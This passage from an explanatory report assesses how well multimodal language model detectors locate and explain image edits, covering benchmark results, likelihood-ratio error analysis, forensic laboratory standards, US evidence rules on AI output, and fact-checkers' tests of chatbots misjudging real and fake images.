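Adding more Qwen-Image edits to the training data helped only up to a point. With the number of Gemini-2.5 edits fixed at 3,000, PIXAR-DG-7B detected 65.0% of edits from unseen editors when trained with 30,000 Qwen-Image edits and 79.6% with 70,000, but only 64.9% with 150,000 and 63.4% with 380,000. *Simple Domain Generalization for Strong Pixel-Level Image Tampering Detection in Modern VLMs* suggests that the Gemini-2.5 edits became too small a share of the training data. Their share of the edited pictures fell from 4% with 70,000 Qwen-Image edits to under 1% with 380,000. However, training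 also stayed at 2,500 steps, which covers only 20,000 pictures at the stated batch size of eight, so the model may never have seen most of the larger collections. The experiment is therefore better evidence against diluting the useful Gemini-2.5 edits than against training longer on more data.

### ManipShield and 25 editors

ManipBench covers a much wider range of editors. Xu, Duan and colleagues used 25 to make 455,000 altered versions of 22,000 photographs. Annotators marked 100,000 of the altered versions with boxes and recorded cues such as blur or an impossible shape. GPT-4o turned the boxes and cues into explanations, which people checked and revised.

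ManipShield, the detector trained on this material, is built on the MLLM InternVL3.5. Three small networks take a vector from a middle layer of the language model and output a verdict, a list of suspicious attributes and a set of boxes. The language model then uses these results and the picture to write the explanation, so a wrong box can lead to a wrong description, as in ForgeryGPT.

The team kept four editors out of training: FLUX-Kontext, Nano-Banana, GPT-Image and Seedream 4. The test includes authentic pictures, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. The team trained AIDE and GroundingDINO on ManipBench, and neither gives explanations.

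| System | Accuracy, all editors | Accuracy, unseen editors | Box IoU, all editors | Box IoU, unseen editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManipShield | 94.7% | 81.5% | 0.749 | 0.709 |
| AIDE | 92.5% | 75.1% | – | – |
| GroundingDINO | – | – | 0.708 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 69.0% | 66.9% | 0.221 | 0.220 |

ManipShield gives explanations without losing accuracy in this comparison, although its lead over GroundingDINO is only 0.04. Some of the results are inconsistent. ManipShield's image-level F1 on the unseen editors is about 0.94, but F1 can be at most 0.90 when accuracy is 81.5%. The full system's IoU is 0.749 in one table and 0.765 in another, and its CSS is 0.815 in the first and 0.892 in the second.

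Matching a generous box is easier than matching scattered pixels, which may partly explain why ManipShield's IoU on unseen editors is above 0.7 while PIXAR-DG's is 0.222. ManipShield may also have benefited from its data. Each photograph has about 20 altered versions, and the main text does not mention keeping them all together in either the training set or the test set. If they were divided between the two, the model could have learned where a test photograph was altered by training on another editor's version of it.

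Detection accuracy fell from about 97% for editors used in training to 81% for other editors. The explanations' CSS barely changed, at 0.81 to 0.84 for the training editors and 0.81 to 0.83 for the others, so readers could not tell from it that the verdicts had become less reliable.

Five experts also rated the explanations, and their scores ranked some models differently from CSS. The experts scored Gemini 2.5 Pro higher than Qwen3-VL (77.2 versus 65.3), but Gemini's CSS was lower (0.632 versus 0.714). ManipShield scored highest on both measures.

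### Detecting the editor instead of the edit

In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors recognise an edit itself or only the tool that made it, using ordinary photographs edited with Nano-Banana. They compared released detectors, three specialist detectors retrained on these edits, and several versions of a small multimodal language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned to write different answers.

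The first two columns of scores in the table come from 1,950 edits and 1,950 authentic photographs. The last column comes from 390 photographs that the researchers edited again with Qwen-Image-Edit, using the same instructions.

| System | AUC, Nano-Banana | IoU, Nano-Banana | AUC, Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIDA-7B, released | 0.580 | 0.004 | 0.611 |
| FakeShield, released | 0.488 | 0.009 | 0.503 |
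| TruFor, released | 0.473 | 0.046 | 0.480 |
| TruFor, retrained | 0.991 | 0.308 | 0.412 |
| MVSS-Net, retrained | 1.000 | 0.352 | 0.690 |
| PIM, retrained | 0.987 | 0.290 | 0.703 |
| MLLM, verdict and boxes | 0.931 | 0.164 | 0.669 |
| MLLM, reasoning before verdict | 0.531 | 0.044 | 0.534 |
| MLLM, weighted verdict before reasoning | 0.872 | 0.075 | 0.643 |

All the released detectors performed close to chance. After retraining, the specialists beat every version of the MLLM on Nano-Banana in both detection and localisation. However, the specialists made 30 training passes over their pictures, while the MLLM made one. The MLLM was also at a disadvantage in localisation because its boxes were scored against masks. On the second editor, TruFor fell below chance, while the other two specialists did about as well as the MLLM without reasoning.

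To find out what the detectors relied on, Nguyen and colleagues made two composites from each of 630 edits. For the first, they put the original pixels back into the edited region of the editor's output. In the lake example, this would be Nano-Banana's version of the scene without the boat. For the second, they pasted only the edited region into the original photograph, so the boat was the only part that came from the editor. They processed all versions the same way and measured how well each detector separated them from the original.

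| Detector | Edit undone, editor's background kept | Only the edited region kept |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor, retrained | 0.824 | 0.719 |
| MVSS-Net, retrained | 0.985 | 0.921 |
| MLLM, verdict and boxes | 0.699 | 0.638 |

All three detectors were better at detecting a Nano-Banana picture with the edit taken out than a picture containing only the edit. They scored near 0.5 on a control with the same kind of seam but no edited content, so they were not simply reacting to the seam. They had mainly learned a trace that Nano-Banana leaves across the whole picture. This also explains why, for 65% of the edits it correctly flagged, the MLLM drew a single box around the entire image, which did not show where the edit was.

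Nano-Banana's output carries an invisible watermark, SynthID. The trace might be that watermark, a side effect of redrawing the picture, or both. When the pictures were shrunk to a quarter of their width and height, TruFor and the MLLM could no longer detect the trace. SynthID was designed to survive such processing, so it is a less likely explanation for those two. MVSS-Net still detected the trace, with an AUC of 0.914, so the test doesn't show whether it was detecting the watermark, the side effect, or both.

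Training the MLLM on five times as many Nano-Banana edits raised its AUC from 0.931 to 0.966 on that editor and from 0.669 to 0.721 on Qwen-Image-Edit. Its AUC on older edits made with DALL-E 2 fell from 0.480 to 0.439. On another collection from 18 editors, no detector the team tested reached an overall AUC of 0.60.

### When the reasoning decides the verdict

The MLLM lost nearly all its ability to detect edits when it had to write its reasons first. To improve the explanations it learned from, the researchers had used a second model to check each claim against the edited picture alone and reject any it couldn't confirm. Human reviewers still judged only 19% of the resulting explanations fully acceptable and another 63% partly acceptable. The main problem was overly specific claims about texture, light or perspective.

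Removing the check hardly changed detection, so bad claims do not seem to be the main problem. The order of the answer and the weighting of the loss mattered more. Writing the verdict first raised the AUC from 0.531 to 0.653. The verdict was still only one of about 288 tokens in the answer, so it contributed very little to the training loss, as in FakeShield. When the researchers assigned half of the loss to the structured answer, which contains the verdict, the AUC rose to 0.872.

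The version that reasons first also allows a test that earlier forensic studies lacked. Nguyen and colleagues took edited pictures that the model had flagged, painted over the region it had cited in its explanation, and asked it for a new verdict. The verdict changed to authentic for 76.6% of the pictures, compared with 36.9% when they painted over a random region of the same shape and 16.7% when they only saved the picture again. For authentic photographs that the model had wrongly flagged, the verdict changed for 67.6% when they painted over the cited region and 36.6% when they painted over a random one.

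The cited region therefore did influence the verdict, even when nobody had edited that region. The model's written reasoning had a stronger effect. When the researchers replaced it with reasoning the model had written for an authentic photograph, the model called every picture authentic. These explanations are largely faithful but often not grounded, and the verdicts are barely better than guessing.

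### Predicting what an edit is for

Nguyen and colleagues also trained some versions of the MLLM to name an edit's most plausible purpose, because removing a warning sign is more likely to hurt someone than swapping one dessert for another. The seven options include harmless decoration, advertising, misinformation and changing someone's identity. The model also rates from 0 to 3 how much harm the picture could do if people believed it.

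Two larger MLLMs supplied the training labels after seeing each original picture and its edited version. They did not see the editing instructions, because their polite wording had made almost every edit seem harmless. The two models agreed on the main purpose of 74% of the local and regional edits used in the experiments, so the labels are partly a matter of judgement.

The researchers tested how well a version of the model that writes no reasoning could identify an edit's purpose. They scored it only on the edits it had flagged, which were about half of the test set. Its answer matched the label for 64.2% of them, while always answering "harmless decoration" would have matched 58.6%. On three kinds of edit that were absent from training (changed facial expressions, moved objects and new lettering styles), it matched 51.2%, while always answering "harmless decoration" would have matched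 79.2%. In that group, it recognised 35.7% of the harmful edits and wrongly labelled 38.6% of the harmless ones as harmful.

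## What would make such a report usable as forensic evidence?

A detector that recognises one editor's pictures but misses another's can still be useful if people know which pictures it works on. Forensic use also requires a known error rate on comparable material, results that others can repeat, a stated procedure, and a clear separation between observations and conclusions. Current reports from multimodal language models fall short on each of these points, though some uses have less strict requirements.

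### What a forensic laboratory has to do

*Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025), from the US Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), describes how a laboratory should examine an image. The examiner starts with two propositions, that the image is authentic and that it is not, and works on a copy so that the original file stays intact. The examination has to cover both the scene (lighting, scale, perspective) and the file (format, metadata, noise). The examiner takes notes throughout, and a second person with comparable training independently reviews the result.

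In one worked example, a laboratory must decide whether any of a set of downloaded pictures was manipulated. The analyst finds no sign of editing software in the metadata. But part of one picture contains 8 by 8 JPEG blocks, which most of the pictures lack, and the light, scale and depth of field in that part don't match the rest of the picture. The analyst concludes that the picture appears to have been manipulated. The report lists the results, the basis for the opinion and the opinion separately, so a reader who rejects the opinion can still use the results.

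SWGDE also warns that a forger can alter a single still picture without leaving detectable traces, so it recommends examining a series of pictures or a video. Most MLLM benchmarks test one picture at a time.

### What a US court requires

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judging reliability, including whether anyone has tested the method, its known or potential error rate, and the standards that control its use.

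Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI system, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers the system's output without an expert, for instance through a witness who merely "pressed the button" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Presumably, no rule squarely stops an officer from testifying that a chatbot found a photograph to be fake, either.

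The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The published version applied Rule 702's four tests to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's summary, describes objections that the rule could cover routine material such as surveillance footage and favour parties who can afford technical experts. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

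In May 2026, the committee held the rule back and redrafted it. The new draft covers only "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, and the opposing party would have to receive reasonable notice.

The redraft has not become law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October on whether Rule 707 and a separate draft, Rule 901(c), were needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as close to shelving the project. One reason for the lack of urgency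 may be that few judges have faced the problem. Only 15 of 931 judges had dealt with a challenge over deepfake evidence, according to a survey reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

### How much is a verdict worth?

A detector can miss a forgery or raise a false alarm on an authentic picture, so its error rate has two parts. Forensic scientists often combine them in a likelihood ratio (LR), which compares the examiner's two propositions:

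LR = P(flagged | manipulated) / P(flagged | authentic)

odds of manipulation after the verdict = odds before × LR

The odds before the verdict come from everything else known about the picture. A verdict with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The table applies the formula to four test results. The last two columns give the chance that a flagged picture is manipulated, first when half of the pictures are manipulated and then when 1 in 100 is.

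| System and test set | Manipulated pictures flagged | Authentic pictures flagged | LR | Half manipulated | 1 in 100 manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeShield, Coverage | 75% | 73% | 1.0 | 51% | 1% |
| FakeShield, DSO | 89% | 63% | 1.4 | 59% | 1% |
| SIDA-13B, PIXAR | 42.8% | 38.0% | 1.1 | 53% | 1% |
| PIXAR-13B, PIXAR | 66.7% | 6.6% | 10.1 | 91% | 9% |

FakeShield's verdict on a picture like those in Coverage is almost worthless as evidence. Its published accuracy of 97% would still sound impressive in court, even though the test included no authentic pictures. PIXAR-13B's verdict has some value, but if only 1 in 100 pictures were manipulated, 91% of the pictures it flagged would be authentic.

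These ratios hold only for pictures like the ones in the tests. *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, from the National Center for State Courts, describes detectors as accurate on clean datasets but "collapsing when faced with real-world fakes". For a photograph sent through a messaging app, a laboratory would need test pictures with the suspected kind of edit, sent through the same app.

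Measuring the false-alarm rate would also require many authentic pictures. If a detector raises no false alarms on n authentic pictures, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A claim of "below 3%" therefore takes about 100 pictures with no false alarms, and "below 1%" takes about 300. A low false-alarm rate is not enough by itself, because a detector can achieve it by flagging almost nothing, as SIDA did on DSO.

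Each claim in the report needs its own error rate. "This photograph is manipulated", "the boat is the altered part" and "the boat has no reflection" are three claims, and the error rate for the first does not apply to the other two. FakeShield's verdicts on AI edits, for example, were far more reliable than its masks of the altered areas.

False alarms also matter in court because a party may claim that genuine evidence is fake. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that the council's guidance treats this as a separate risk from forged evidence. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court rejected claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated, because nothing supported them. A chatbot's false alarm could give such a claim apparent support.

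### Would a second run agree?

Chatbots usually pick each token at random, according to the probabilities that the model computes. If the model gives "manipulated" a probability of p and "authentic" the rest, the chance that two runs agree is

p² + (1 − p)²

If a model samples its verdict at random and picks one of two options with probability p = 0.7, two runs on the same picture would disagree 42% of the time. Always taking the most probable token removes this variation, but then p = 0.51 and p = 0.99 produce the same verdict, and the reader can't tell how close the call was. SIDA's classifier could give the same verdict every time while randomly sampled explanations gave different reasons for it.

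The company hosting a chatbot may also replace the model before the case comes to trial. To make an examination repeatable, the laboratory needs a fixed copy of the model and a record of the prompt, settings and input file.

A calibrated confidence score would help readers judge close calls. FakeShield's written verdict does not include one. One could ask a chatbot for a percentage, but it would generate the number as text, with no guarantee that it matched the model's actual accuracy. Chen's direct classifier was well calibrated on GenImage, but it may not be on compressed photographs from a real case. SWGDE advises against reporting numerical probabilities without a proper scientific foundation, which would exclude a chatbot's own estimate.

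### Procedure, findings and interpretation

An MLLM that receives only pixels can't examine the metadata or file format, so it can carry out only part of the procedure. ForgeryVCR is better suited to documentation because it records which tools it called and what maps they produced. Another examiner can run the same tools on the same file and compare the maps.

The explanations also tend to mix findings with interpretation. For example, "The boat's missing reflection indicates that it was added" combines an observation with a conclusion. An examiner would first record that the pier's posts have visible reflections and the boat does not, and then consider whether ripples or the camera angle could account for the difference.

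SWGDE also tells laboratories to limit the influence of expectations, for example by keeping irrelevant information from the examiner and by having the second examiner work blind. By contrast, the models that wrote the training texts for FakeShield and ForgeryVCR were given the answer in advance. A forensic report also has to include negative results, such as a map that shows nothing, because they may support the proposition that the picture is authentic.

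### Full Fact's test of chatbots

Most people who check a picture with AI will use a chatbot rather than a forensic system. Over five months, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok about images, videos and claims circulating online, before and after it published its own articles about them. In an analysis published in August, it recorded 39 major errors.

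Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and ChatGPT all described an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash also treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Both Gemini 2.5 models still described the Earth image as real after Full Fact's article appeared, and Grok still did the same with the human chain. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error, describing real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

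Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. The sample also came from material that was already misleading people, which is probably harder than the average picture. Some of the errors had nothing to do with manipulation. For example, Grok and ChatGPT misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as showing Tel Aviv. SWGDE treats identifying a scene's location as content analysis, separate from authentication, and even a perfect mask would not have shown where the video was filmed.

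In an earlier test, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs, all genuine, from major news agencies and asked whether each was real, and where and when it was taken, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. NDTV's *When AI Tries To Identify AI* reports that all seven failed to identify the photographs' origins correctly. It also reports that Gemini described a picture made with Gemini as a genuine photograph of a protest.

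### Do readable reasons help the examiner?

Written reasons are useful because an examiner can test them. If the reason given is that a boat has no reflection, the examiner can look at the water below it. A specific reason is useful even when it is wrong, because if the examiner finds the reflection, that shows the report is unreliable.

The model's reasons also affect what the examiner notices. Someone who has just read that a reflection is missing may mistake a faint reflection for ripples, and a remark about "irregular noise" can't be checked by eye. Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations made most AI judges more willing to accept wrong answers, and people may react similarly. A laboratory could reduce the risk by having the examiner record observations before opening the model's report, though this takes some of the time the report was meant to save.

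Existing user studies on IFDL-VLM, EviStress and ForgeryTalker collected votes, rankings and ratings of the output, which show what people like but not whether the output is usable as evidence. A more useful study would give examiners the same pictures with a verdict alone, a verdict and mask, or a verdict, mask and explanation. Some of the outputs would be wrong, and the researchers would count how often examiners accepted the wrong ones.

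Jurors would have even less protection than examiners because they can't run the tools themselves. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) argues that US evidence law rests on an unstated premise that the people who decide authenticity can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. A fluent but wrong explanation would make it harder for them to tell the difference.

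### Three uses, three costs

Sorting pictures for human review is the least demanding use. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 pictures, 100 of them manipulated, and a detector performs as PIXAR-13B did on its own test. It would flag about 67 manipulated pictures and 653 authentic ones, so a reviewer would examine 720 pictures instead of 10,000. Each false alarm takes a few minutes to check. The 33 missed forgeries matter more because nobody looks at them again. A lower cut-off would catch some of them but raise more false alarms. Written explanations add little at this stage and take time to generate. At the speeds reported in separate papers, FakeShield would need about 19 hours for the archive, and the specialist model SparseViT about seven minutes.

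Drafting a report from measured findings relies more on the model's writing and less on its forensic ability. In SWGDE's example, the analyst had already recorded the JPEG blocks and the mismatches in light, scale and depth of field. A language model could turn these notes into readable paragraphs, and the examiner could check every sentence against the notes and delete any finding that had no source. The model's likely mistakes are inventing a detail, overstating a conclusion or attaching a comment to the wrong region, as can happen when a system reports what other networks found. A careful examiner can catch all of these before signing the report, and still answers for it as the witness.

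When the model itself produces the finding, the people relying on it have no independent measurement to check it against. A false alarm could discredit a genuine photograph that clears a defendant, and a missed forgery could lead to a wrongful conviction. This use therefore requires a fixed system with repeatable results, an expert who can explain how it works, and separate error rates on comparable pictures for the verdict, the region and the reasons.
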